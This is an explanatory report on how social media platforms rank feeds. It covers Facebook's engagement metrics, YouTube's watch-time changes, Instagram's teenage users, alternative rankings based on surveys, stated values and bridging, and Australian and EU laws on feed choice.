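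Life satisfaction is also an insensitive measure of a feed's quality, because people spend most of their day on other things. Participants in the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. If a better ranking made each of those minutes 10 points better on a 100-point scale and changed nothing else, a person's average over 16 waking hours would rise by less than half a point. An experiment would need a very large number of participants to detect that, even though people would notice a 10-point improvement in what they were reading.

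People can be better off in ways that don't show up in their answers to questions about happiness. One commuter finds instructions for claiming a refund and gets the train fare back, while another spends the same ten minutes answering an insult. A month later, they might give identical answers. The first commuter was still better served, and would say so if someone described both feeds and asked which they would have preferred.

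A null result also applies only to the rankings that researchers compared. Participants got either a chronological feed already shaped by past recommendations or a ranking meant mainly to reduce political hostility. Nobody got a feed designed to show what they would endorse on reflection, so it is still unknown how far the platforms' usual rankings fall short of the best feasible one.

Every experiment described here also changed the feed for only a small minority of users. Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarisation further, because the people who write posts would adapt to it. They couldn't alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. A company could change the feed for everyone, including on phones, and measure the results on millions of people over several years.

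## What have the platforms' own experiments and documents shown?

Facebook, Instagram and YouTube test ranking changes on far more people than outside researchers can, and some of the results have become public. Staff repeatedly found that ranking by a measure of engagement promoted posts users disliked. Managers mostly accepted corrections that reduced use only slightly, sometimes after years of delay, and held back those that reduced it more. Frances Haugen supplied many of the leaked Facebook documents, and lawyers suing the companies chose the court exhibits, so both collections are skewed toward embarrassing material. YouTube's published history of its own changes is skewed toward favourable material.

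### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and the company's data scientists never fully worked out why. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour exchanges between friends and family over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He said this would be better for users' well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, reported from leaked documents that the company also made the change because staff feared that people who had stopped interacting would eventually leave.

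The new objective was a points total called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes how Facebook set the points in just over a month. Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also gave some posts extra likes or comments and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write, so the weights partly reflected what would get users posting again. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment with about five or more different words earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was belonging to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

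In the earlier example of two posts about late trains, the refund instructions would score 0.70 and the insult 1.94, given the same invented probabilities and replies long enough to earn 30 points. But if a friend had written the instructions and a stranger the insult, the multiplier would cut the insult's score to 0.58 and the friend's post would rank higher, which is roughly what Zuckerberg had promised. However, the algorithm also gave a post credit for what Facebook called "downstream MSI", the comments and shares it was likely to collect further down a chain of reshares, often among people the reader had never met.

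Problems appeared within months. Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the success of its list of things white people are guilty of saying. The list had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw the same problem at other popular publishers. The researcher wrote that the incentives did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

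Political parties complained too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties and publishers have an interest in blaming an algorithm for what they chose to post, so the surveys of users are better evidence that the ranking got worse for readers.

The change worked for the company, in that more people used Facebook each day and the decline in comments slowed. It is less clear whether people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had said they would. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, while Metz, citing an internal note from 2019, reports that time spent looking at the News Feed rose.

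In spring 2020, Facebook cut back downstream MSI for posts about health and civic matters after tests showed that this would reduce false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, proposed extending the change to other posts. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." A leaked Facebook plan for a similar test also lists "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions" (visits to the app) among the results to check, so Facebook was judging a correction to MSI partly by whether it lowered MSI.

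The company was more willing to move away from MSI when the metric stopped helping it grow. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased sessions and that ranking public content would do more to increase them. According to court findings reported by PPC Land, by 2025 people spent only 17% of their time on Facebook looking at friends' posts.

Facebook also began to reduce political content in 2021, citing user surveys. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts by 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other pages rose. Meta reversed the policy in 2025.

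### The weight on the angry reaction

Facebook's treatment of the "angry" emoji is the best-documented example of a single weight going wrong. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reconstructs its history from the leaked documents. The table shows how many likes each reaction was worth.

| Date | Love | Angry |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
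| September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so signals a stronger response. An employee warned early on that giving emoji reactions more weight could favour "controversial" posts and let in more abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg told a user that people could choose the angry face to show they disliked something, although the algorithm would then show them more of it.

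In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the weight that July and again later in the year, but managers did not change it. One objection was that a cut would treat some emotions as worth more than others, and an employee pointed out that anger might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Research in 2020 found that users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts. Metz adds that staff asked the communications department whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

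After Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. This is probably because angry clicks made up little of the total score but were concentrated on some of the worst posts. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry clicks would have added only about 2 billion points to the 63 billion from likes. Facebook had kept a harmful weight for three years without needing it for growth, which looks more like caution and inertia than greed.

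### Posts users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and found that posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated "bad for the world". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) described what happened next in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, using an internal summary they had seen.

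A Facebook team trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. People saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote. The team then tried a weaker version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This version left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but didn't reduce sessions or time spent, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent.

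The summary is strong evidence that a fall in sessions could stop a change the team otherwise considered good, but weaker evidence that Facebook failed the people reading the feed. Someone might call a celebrity scandal bad for the world and still want to read about it, in which case the first version took away something they enjoyed. Or people might have opened the app less because nothing in it was making them angry. Roose and colleagues give no figure for the fall, and it's impossible to tell from sessions alone which explanation is right.

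After the presidential election that November, Facebook temporarily gave more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. Some employees asked to keep the "nicer news feed", but an executive said the company had never planned to make the emergency changes permanent. In a staff survey that month, about half of employees thought Facebook was having a positive impact on the world. An employee could have held that view and still wanted to keep the nicer feed.

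### YouTube's changes of objective

YouTube used to recommend videos to maximise views, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. YouTube's *Why We Focus on Watch Time* explained that the system would now favour videos that lengthened a person's whole visit, including whatever they watched next. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said longer viewing also gave video-makers more chances to earn money.

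*On YouTube's recommendation system*, an account YouTube published in 2021, reports that views fell by 20% at once when the company added watch time to its recommendation system. The company presents the drop as a sacrifice it made to give viewers more value. But watch time rose immediately, so YouTube had traded one kind of engagement for another that also suited its business.

Watch time also had a flaw. The executive who wrote the 2021 account says he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts only the time spent on videos rated four or five, which it calls "valued watchtime". Suppose a viewer spends ten minutes on a repair guide and gives it five stars, then forty minutes on a compilation of accidents and gives it two. The compilation has four times as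 much watch time as the guide but no valued watchtime.

Most people never fill in the survey, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube holds back some real survey answers to check the predictions. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed the algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", judged by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. YouTube also still uses clicks and watch time, and it doesn't publish how much each signal counts.

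The company also reports a case in which both users and the business gained. When it demoted sensational tabloid videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on them. If that is typical, some videos that attract clicks also drive viewers away, and a company that thinks long term has a commercial reason to remove them.

Court exhibits suggest that satisfaction ratings missed prolonged, unintended use. The Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026), a list compiled by a campaign group, includes YouTube slides on autoplay from September 2021 with the comment "How are we measuring wellbeing? Current answer – we're not?" In an undated draft, staff named the two biggest challenges for teenagers' well-being on YouTube as low-quality recommendations and "prolonged unintentional use". Rating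 each video can help with the first but may miss the second, because someone can give five stars to each of thirty short videos and still regret spending an hour watching them.

### Instagram and its teenage users

A 2016 internal email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", according to The Next Web's *'The young ones are the best ones'*. The email became an exhibit in one of several trials in 2026 over harm to young users. By 2019 the company had research on how some teens experienced their time on Instagram. One slide, listed by The Tech Oversight Project, reads "Teens can't switch off from Instagram even if they want to."

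Instagram's remedies mostly changed parts of the app other than the ranking. It tested hiding like counts on posts, hoping people would feel less pressure. Tomas Kabbabe, a senior data scientist at Instagram, told a Tennessee jury that this helped a minority of teenagers but bothered most, who wanted to see what was popular, so the company made it optional. Instagram also introduced time limits and reminders that parents can set. The legal news service MLex (2026) reports that Tessa Lyons, Instagram's vice president of product, testified that 67% of teenagers log off within five minutes of a reminder.

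It is disputed whether Instagram still ranks content to maximize time spent. Thomas Wynter, a senior researcher at Meta, wrote in a private chat in 2023 that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", for teenagers as much as for adults. He thought the safety tools Meta cited in its defence didn't address the complaints against the company. MLex also reports that he called himself a critic of Meta's legal strategy but believed in its efforts to reduce harmful content. Lyons testified that the algorithm is "not tuned to maximize time spent" but to "drive value for people".

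Both could be right, since engagement includes more than time. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist said the goal for teenagers was more sessions, while admitting that their time in the app had been rising. Lyons gave a commercial reason for not pursuing time. MLex quotes her as saying that Instagram shows fewer ads later in a long visit and that those ads are worth less. If so, 50% more scrolling brings in less than 50% more revenue, and the company gains more from frequent visits. A teenager who opens the app twenty times a day for three minutes each spends the same hour on it as one who opens it once for an hour, but counts for twenty times as many sessions. A goal of more sessions therefore does little to help someone who can't stop checking their phone.

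These exhibits are better evidence that Meta knew about overuse than that its ranking caused it. Much of the testimony was about notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll, which a company could change without changing how it ranks posts. Lyons also recalled that only a low single-digit percentage of teenagers said their use was harming their lives.

### The companies' defence

Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, made the fullest public case for the company's ranking in *You and the Algorithm* (2021). It compares the feed to a dinner for which one partner buys the ingredients and the other cooks. Users supply the ingredients by choosing their friends, pages and groups, and the algorithm cooks them. In a passage quoted by The Independent, Clegg wrote that Facebook's systems are "not designed to reward provocative content" and reduce the reach of sensational and misleading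 posts. The dinner comparison fits a feed of friends' posts better than one full of recommendations from strangers. It also leaves out that a partner can ask whether you liked the meal and, unlike Facebook, doesn't earn more when you stay longer.

On that last point, Clegg told The Verge in 2023 that Meta does regularly survey its users, and that it also uses "slower time signals", meaning their satisfaction with the app as a whole. He said the company had no incentive to keep people doomscrolling, because "you're just simply not going to retain people over time". Staff made the same argument internally. A Facebook employee said in a training video about the 2018 change that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. In 2021 TikTok staff wrote that the belief that the app was addictive put users off more than anything else, and argued for better tools to manage "compulsive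 usage".

Companies face commercial pressure to keep users satisfied, but that pressure is limited. People leave a platform when they would be better off without it or on a rival, not just because a better ranking is possible. The risk of losing users restrains a company whose platform has negative net value for them, but a platform with positive net value can go for years with a ranking far worse for them than it could be.

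The companies have stronger evidence against switching ranking off. In a leaked 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee described the evidence for ranking as "extensive, and nearly universal". People liked ranked feeds more than chronological ones, and use dropped immediately when the company disabled ranking. The employee was writing for colleagues and was willing to criticise the system. The employee's main worry, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, was that ranking hides dull acquaintances' posts and so removes the drawback of befriending people one barely knows. Users then share less about their own lives. Facebook's internal critics wanted better ranking, and Tech Policy Press notes that the leaked papers never mention a chronological feed as a reasonable alternative.

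Companies can also question what surveys measure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court found that surveys of users' feelings about Meta's apps mostly reflected the tone of press coverage. That is a fair objection to general surveys about Facebook, but a much weaker one to surveys about a post the user has just seen, which Facebook and YouTube both run.

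### A wrong proxy or a knowing choice?

MSI began largely as a wrong proxy. Facebook wanted more conversation between friends, partly for its own benefit, but used a point system that also rewarded quarrels between strangers. YouTube's clicks and watch time were similarly flawed, and the company replaced or supplemented each after seeing what it rewarded. A wrong proxy is no longer an innocent mistake once the people in charge know what is wrong with it, and Facebook had survey evidence against its new ranking by the summer of 2018. In one internal study, staff explained that outrage drew disproportionate engagement and that "our algorithms presume that users like that content and want more of it".

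That study comes from a BBC investigation, republished by MyJoyOnline, that also includes a more serious allegation from a former Meta engineer. He said that, to compete with TikTok, senior managers had told his team to stop limiting harmful but legal posts "because the stock price is down". Meta denies deliberately amplifying harmful content for financial gain. The engineer is anonymous, but his account fits the documented decisions on downstream MSI and "bad for the world", in which Facebook limited a correction to protect its growth metrics. On the other side, Lyons testified that many of Instagram's restrictions for teenagers reduce the time they spend on it, and the company kept them.

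Even when documents show that a platform chose growth, the choice may not have gone against users' interests. Feiner, reporting from the competition trial, describes a 2021 Facebook experiment that led people to share more of their own posts but also to spend less time on the app and open it less often. The government's lawyer argued that the result was bad for Facebook because it could show fewer ads. Tom Alison, the head of Facebook, suggested that people had missed out on posts they cared about more, such as those from a support group. Both explanations fit the figures. To choose between them, Facebook would have to ask the people whose visits fell which of the two feeds they preferred.

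## Can a feed be ranked differently without losing what makes the service useful?

Companies can improve a feed's ranking without losing users, at least when the change is modest. When Facebook began to predict survey answers as well as engagement for its short videos, people rated the videos more highly and engaged more. This matters because a platform has a ranking shortfall only if a better ranking is feasible, and companies often object that they would lose users if they switched.

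The objection is well founded for chronological feeds. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, gathered public evidence and the views of staff from seven large platforms. They note that a chronological feed cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram in the 2020 election experiment. People whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

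A company can keep ranking posts but change what it ranks them by. The table shows the main ways to do this and where researchers or companies have tried them.

| Change to the ranking | Where they tried it | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring posts for quality | Live on Facebook and YouTube | Lower at first, higher later |
| Predicting survey answers | Live on Facebook | Higher |
| Inferring value from return visits | Simulated users | Not tested on people |
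| Ranking by values the user chooses | A test website showing users' own X posts | Not measured |
| Favouring posts both parties would value | Browser extension on Facebook, Reddit and X | Lower on X, no clear change elsewhere |
| Letting users adjust the feed | Live on most large platforms | Few people use the controls |

### Quality scores and the length of a test

A quality score rates the post itself, for example on whether it is clickbait, and is the same for every reader. Companies get these scores from paid raters, from models trained on raters' judgements or from simple rules. Facebook once used fewer of these scores to rank posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active.

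YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos followed the same pattern. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but YouTube reported that it later rose.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. If they had relied on such short tests, Facebook might have dropped its clickbait scores and YouTube might have kept promoting tabloid videos. A fall in engagement during a brief test is therefore weak evidence that a change makes the service less useful. Two years of continued use is better evidence of usefulness, though people can also keep using something out of habit.

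Quality scores can also replace the reader's tastes with the raters'. A rater may give a low score to celebrity gossip that someone happily reads every evening, and that score will push it down that person's feed too.

### Predicting survey answers

A company that ranks by survey answers has to predict most of them, as YouTube does with its star ratings. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains how Facebook does this for Reels, its short videos.

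Facebook asks people in randomly chosen viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5, and Facebook converts each answer into a yes or a no. It then trains a small model to predict the answer, using inputs that include predictions the main ranking system already makes. Facebook adds the predicted chance of a "yes" to the formula that ranks the videos. Videos with a high chance get a modest boost, and those with a low chance move down.

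When Facebook's older rules identified a video as matching a person's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In a live test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention but gives no figure.

This is the best evidence that a large platform can rank its feed more to users' liking without losing them. It comes from the company itself. The company added survey answers to a ranking still based on engagement, so the evidence doesn't show what would happen if those answers counted for much more.

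The survey question is also a limited standard. A man trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches his interests "a great deal". If the ranking then showed him more betting videos, his ratings and engagement would both go up, but he would be worse off.

Predictions can also be poor for individual posts. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically correlated at about 0.2 with the real ones. Predictions that weak can still improve a feed on average, because small gains add up over thousands of posts, but they will often be wrong about a particular person's answer.

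### Which question to ask

Small differences in survey wording change the answers. People tend to give a post 4 or 5 out of 5 when asked whether it was worth their time, because most posts meet that low standard. YouTube dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large platform. The researchers, all at Meta, collected at least 58,000 answers to each question and checked whether the answers helped predict who would return to watch videos the next day.

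| Information used | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| Plus "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Plus "How likely or unlikely are you to return […] to view more posts like this?" | 83.0% |

They then used the last question in the platform's live ranking for 14 days. A model estimated the chance that a user would say "likely" or "very likely". The system raised videos with a chance above 0.76, lowered those below 0.38 and left the rest alone. Taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content by 1.36%, while visits per user rose by 0.03%, or about three extra visits in every 10,000. (The paper labels these changes both as percentages and as percentage points, but only percentages make sense for a count of visits.)

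The new ranking cut complaints without reducing visits. But of the three questions, the one about time well spent comes closest to reflective preference, and it didn't improve the prediction of return visits. A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted return visits would drop that one and ask people whether they expected to come back, even though someone who can't stop scrolling might truthfully answer "very likely".

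This doesn't show that ranking by "worth your time" would lose users. Answers to that question may matter for whether people still visit next year even if they don't predict whether people visit tomorrow, and answers bunched at the top of the scale are hard to learn from. When Facebook used predicted answers to rank political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

A company can also use a survey to present its own judgement as its users'. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a change it already wanted to make. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may well be right, but answers to a question chosen for that purpose are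 poor evidence that users want it.

Even honest answers can produce a flattering feed, as when the feed built from Twitter users' ratings removed mostly the other side's posts.

### Inferring value from return visits

Another approach uses the timing of people's return visits instead of surveys. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, start from the same two decision-makers as Kleinberg's model, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. They assume that a visit full of moreish posts makes a person more likely to return soon but that this effect fades quickly, while a visit that was worth the time has a weaker initial effect that lasts longer.

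Their model gives the rate at which a person returns at any moment:

rate of return = μ + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

Here μ is how often the person would visit without any pull from past visits. The sum runs over all past visits, and *s* is the number of days since each one. The strength of the impulsive pull, α₁, depends on how moreish the posts in that visit were, and the strength of the other pull, α₂, depends on how valuable they were. β₁ and β₂ set how fast each pull fades, and β₁ is larger, so the impulsive pull fades faster.

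The table shows how much each of two visits adds to the person's rate of return, in visits per day. The fading rates (4 and 1) come from the researchers' simulations, and the strengths are invented.

| Time since the visit | Moreish visit (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Valuable visit (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

In both cases, each visit directly prompts half a further visit on average in the long run, so a company that only counted returns would rate the two equally. It could tell them apart by looking at when the returns happen. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a company with enough data could work out both what tempts a person and what the person values. It could then rank posts by value alone.

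The only test of the method used data generated from the model. Ranking by estimated value gave the simulated user the most value the set-up allowed. Ranking by value and moreishness combined, which stood in for engagement, gave little more than half that value once the two conflicted even slightly. When the pulls of value and moreishness faded at the same rate, the method could no longer separate them.

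The results show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but nobody has checked whether they do. One test used about a million visits by a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many, so a company would have to pool data from similar people. The proof also assumes that what a person sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds learn from every visit.

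The researchers acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction, in which people keep returning regardless of how good their visits are. The method would wrongly count those returns as evidence of lasting value. It could also undervalue posts that solve a problem for good, since a commuter who learns how to claim a refund may have no reason to come back for more advice.

### Ranking by values the user chooses

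Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users say which values they want to see more or less of. The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and scores it from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. On a set of 4,562 posts that people had also scored, the model was off the average human score by 0.95 points, compared with 1.07 for an individual human judge.

The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the system ranks posts by the weighted sum of their scores. Suppose a user sets caring to 1 and power to −0.5. If the model scores the train refund instructions 4 for caring and 0 for power, their weighted sum is 4. If it scores the insult to commuters 0 for caring and 4 for power, the weighted sum is −2 and the insult goes to the bottom.

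The researchers then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by values. A browser extension collected posts from each participant's own "For You" feed on X, and a test website showed two versions side by side, one ranked by values and one by X. In the first experiment, 141 people tried to identify the feed that reflected a value they held strongly. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best with some concrete values, such as caring (89.7%), but no better than chance (47.1%) with "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting other people.

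In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Most people want more than one thing from a feed, so the lower figure is probably closer to what a real product would achieve.

People can recognise a feed without liking it. Participants used the system for one session, and the researchers didn't measure whether they enjoyed these feeds more, spent longer on them or would return to them. Participants tended to choose more posts about caring and equality than X had shown them. That may be what they want on reflection, or they may be like Netflix users who save highbrow films and never watch them.

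A reader could also turn down every value that conflicts with their own and end up in an echo chamber. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can suppress a value relative to other users. This would put the designer's judgement above the user's, as the list of 19 values and the model's scoring already do to some extent. The researchers warn that language models may favour values common in Western countries, and all their participants lived in the United States.

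### Approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 60% of Democrats but only 2% of Republicans would value an attack on a Republican senator, while 25% of each would value a report on flood repairs. With equal numbers of readers from each party, the attack averages 31% and the flood report 25%. A simple bridging rule might rank posts by the lower of their two figures, which would put the flood report, at 25%, above the attack, at 2%.

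Companies have some experience with this idea. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments drawing engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter uses a similar rule to decide which user-written fact-checking notes to display, and its researchers found that the notes it favoured were more helpful and better at correcting false information.

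One of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge replaced political posts in the feeds of 1,433 people with ones likely to appeal to both parties. Stray and colleagues found no clear reduction in polarisation from this ranking alone. People spent less time on X and about the same time on Facebook and Reddit.

The other four rankings tended to have the opposite effect on time. Averaged over all five rankings, people spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Researchers had often assumed that any departure from a platform's own ranking would reduce use. The rise on X suggests that its ranking was not the best one for keeping people on the site, at least on computers. So a company's use of a particular ranking doesn't prove that every alternative would drive users away. However, satisfaction fell slightly overall in the trial.

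Bridging also has a built-in bias towards what both sides already accept. A post exposing the mistreatment of an unpopular minority might appeal to neither the average Republican nor the average Democrat, and a true claim that embarrasses one party will often rank below a pleasant one that embarrasses nobody. Stray and colleagues say they want to make conflict constructive rather than remove it, but a rule based on shared approval can't distinguish necessary conflict from needless conflict.

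Extensions like theirs, and the one Piccardi and colleagues used on X, let outsiders test rankings that companies haven't offered. Their main drawback is a limited supply of posts. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge started from the top 30 to 50 items each platform had selected, whereas a company could choose from everything on its platform. A company's own tests are therefore more realistic, but outsiders usually have to rely on what it chooses to publish about them.

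### Controls that users set themselves

Users can also use settings or a "see less" button to indicate what they want in their feeds. TikTok's "Not Interested" button and Instagram's "Your Algorithm", an editable list of interests, show that such controls can work.

However, few people use these controls. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at most a few per cent of users adjust their feeds in any way other than following accounts. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls easier to find or prompting people to use them. These figures predate "Your Algorithm", but Instagram's earlier experience with hiding like counts shows how much the default setting affects use. Only 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to switch the feature on themselves, but 35% left it on when Instagram switched it on for them.

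Many people never adjust their feeds, but that may not mean they are content with them. Defenders of present rankings can argue that it does, because the other 65% changed the setting back, which suggests that people use a control when something bothers them enough. A missing like count is easy to notice, though, and people who can't see the posts a better ranking would have chosen may not know that they have anything to fix. In surveys by Meta, young users also said they found changing their notification settings overwhelming.

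The few people who do use controls can improve the feed for everyone else. In 2022, Facebook trained a model on signals such as taps on the "X" that hides a post, and used it to predict which posts other people would dislike. When Facebook added this model to the ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%.

Using one person's complaints to rank another's feed also encourages people to manipulate the ranking. Some Twitter users reported or hid posts to promote their own account or cause. Platforms respond by capping the effect of such signals or by giving less weight to users who abuse them. Controls that affect only the user's own feed avoid this problem, but they help only the people who find them. If platforms have to offer a choice of feed, as Australia plans to require, the effect will therefore depend heavily on which feed is the default.

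## Do laws and courts treat the ranking separately from the service?

Some lawmakers now write separate rules for the ranking and for the service. One Australian law keeps children under 16 from having social media accounts, and another, passed on 25 November 2026, will let other users turn off a platform's recommendations without leaving the platform. In the United States, families and states have won money and changes by suing over platform design, but the ranking is the hardest part of the design to challenge under American law.

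### Australia's age limit

Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Bill 2024*, written by Fraser and Griffiths for the country's Parliamentary Library, describes this duty. The law takes the whole platform away from under-16s, which makes sense if the platform's net value for them is negative. A poor ranking alone wouldn't justify it, because a fifteen-year-old with a rare illness would lose their support network along with the bad feed.

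If social media is a collective trap for teenagers, a ban has one advantage over leaving the decision to each family, because a whole class leaves together. The ban has this advantage only if most of the class leaves.

Even Australia's age limit for social media depends partly on ranking. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Updates to social media minimum age rules* lists features that now help to define a covered platform: recommender systems tied to a user's account, endless feeds, visible like counts and posts that disappear. A service with none of these appears to fall outside the limit, so a company could in principle keep its young users by removing personalised ranking and the other three features.

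### "My Feed, My Way"

The newer law, the Digital Duty of Care, covers games, apps and AI chatbots as well as social media. The government calls the law's rule on feeds "My Feed, My Way". According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, either one that includes personalised recommendations or one that shows the friends and creators they follow. Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, reports that platforms must also keep the switch between feeds easy to find.

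The law takes effect after twelve months, so the choice should appear in late 2027. The communications minister can specify which services must offer it and how the controls work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The maximum fine for breaching the duty of care is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and Australians can also sue platforms that breach it. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if his party wins the 2028 election, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026).

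Turning off recommendations doesn't necessarily turn off engagement-based ranking. GeekRadar points out that the second option determines which accounts the posts come from but not their order. If the commuter follows both the person who wrote the refund instructions and the person who insults commuters, the company could still sort their posts by predicted replies and put the insult first, unless the minister's rules prevent it. The choice of feeds also doesn't require a company to improve its ranking.

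Other parts of the law could apply more directly to the ranking. Platforms must assess the risks of addictive design and reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm. If a feed keeps showing a girl posts that encourage eating disorders, deleting one post won't stop it from recommending others, so the company might have to change how it recommends posts. But a feed can waste an adult's evenings without causing serious harm in the legal sense. UTS (2026) also found little in the September draft to suggest that the duty would cover risks to democracy or elections, which the European Union's law covers.

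### On or off by default

Pearlman (2026) writes in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have preferred platforms to leave the algorithm off until a user asks for it. One of them, the software engineering professor Rashina Hoda, worried that "inertia" would keep many people on whatever feed they already had. Secomb reports in *Anika Wells’ social media algorithm laws questioned* that the government describes its approach as a "neutral choice".

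Instagram's experience with hiding like counts supports Hoda's worry. A notification that makes everyone choose would avoid relying on inertia in either direction. But if people can dismiss it, the feed they get after doing so becomes the default.

An algorithm-free default would have drawbacks too. Some people who prefer recommendations would go without them because they never got round to turning them on. The experiments with chronological feeds also found no gain in life satisfaction that would justify presuming everyone is better off without recommendations. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, supported letting people choose: "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them."

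A person's answer to a prompt is probably better evidence of what they want than a pause over a video, but it doesn't solve a self-control problem. Someone who turns recommendations off on Sunday can turn them back on at midnight on Monday, and an easy-to-find switch makes that easier. The phone limits in the *Digital Addiction* experiment worked partly because people usually couldn't override them immediately.

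### Europe's option without profiling

Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer, for each recommender system, at least one version that isn't based on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. A chronological feed would qualify, but so would a feed that showed everyone the country's most popular posts, which would still reward engagement.

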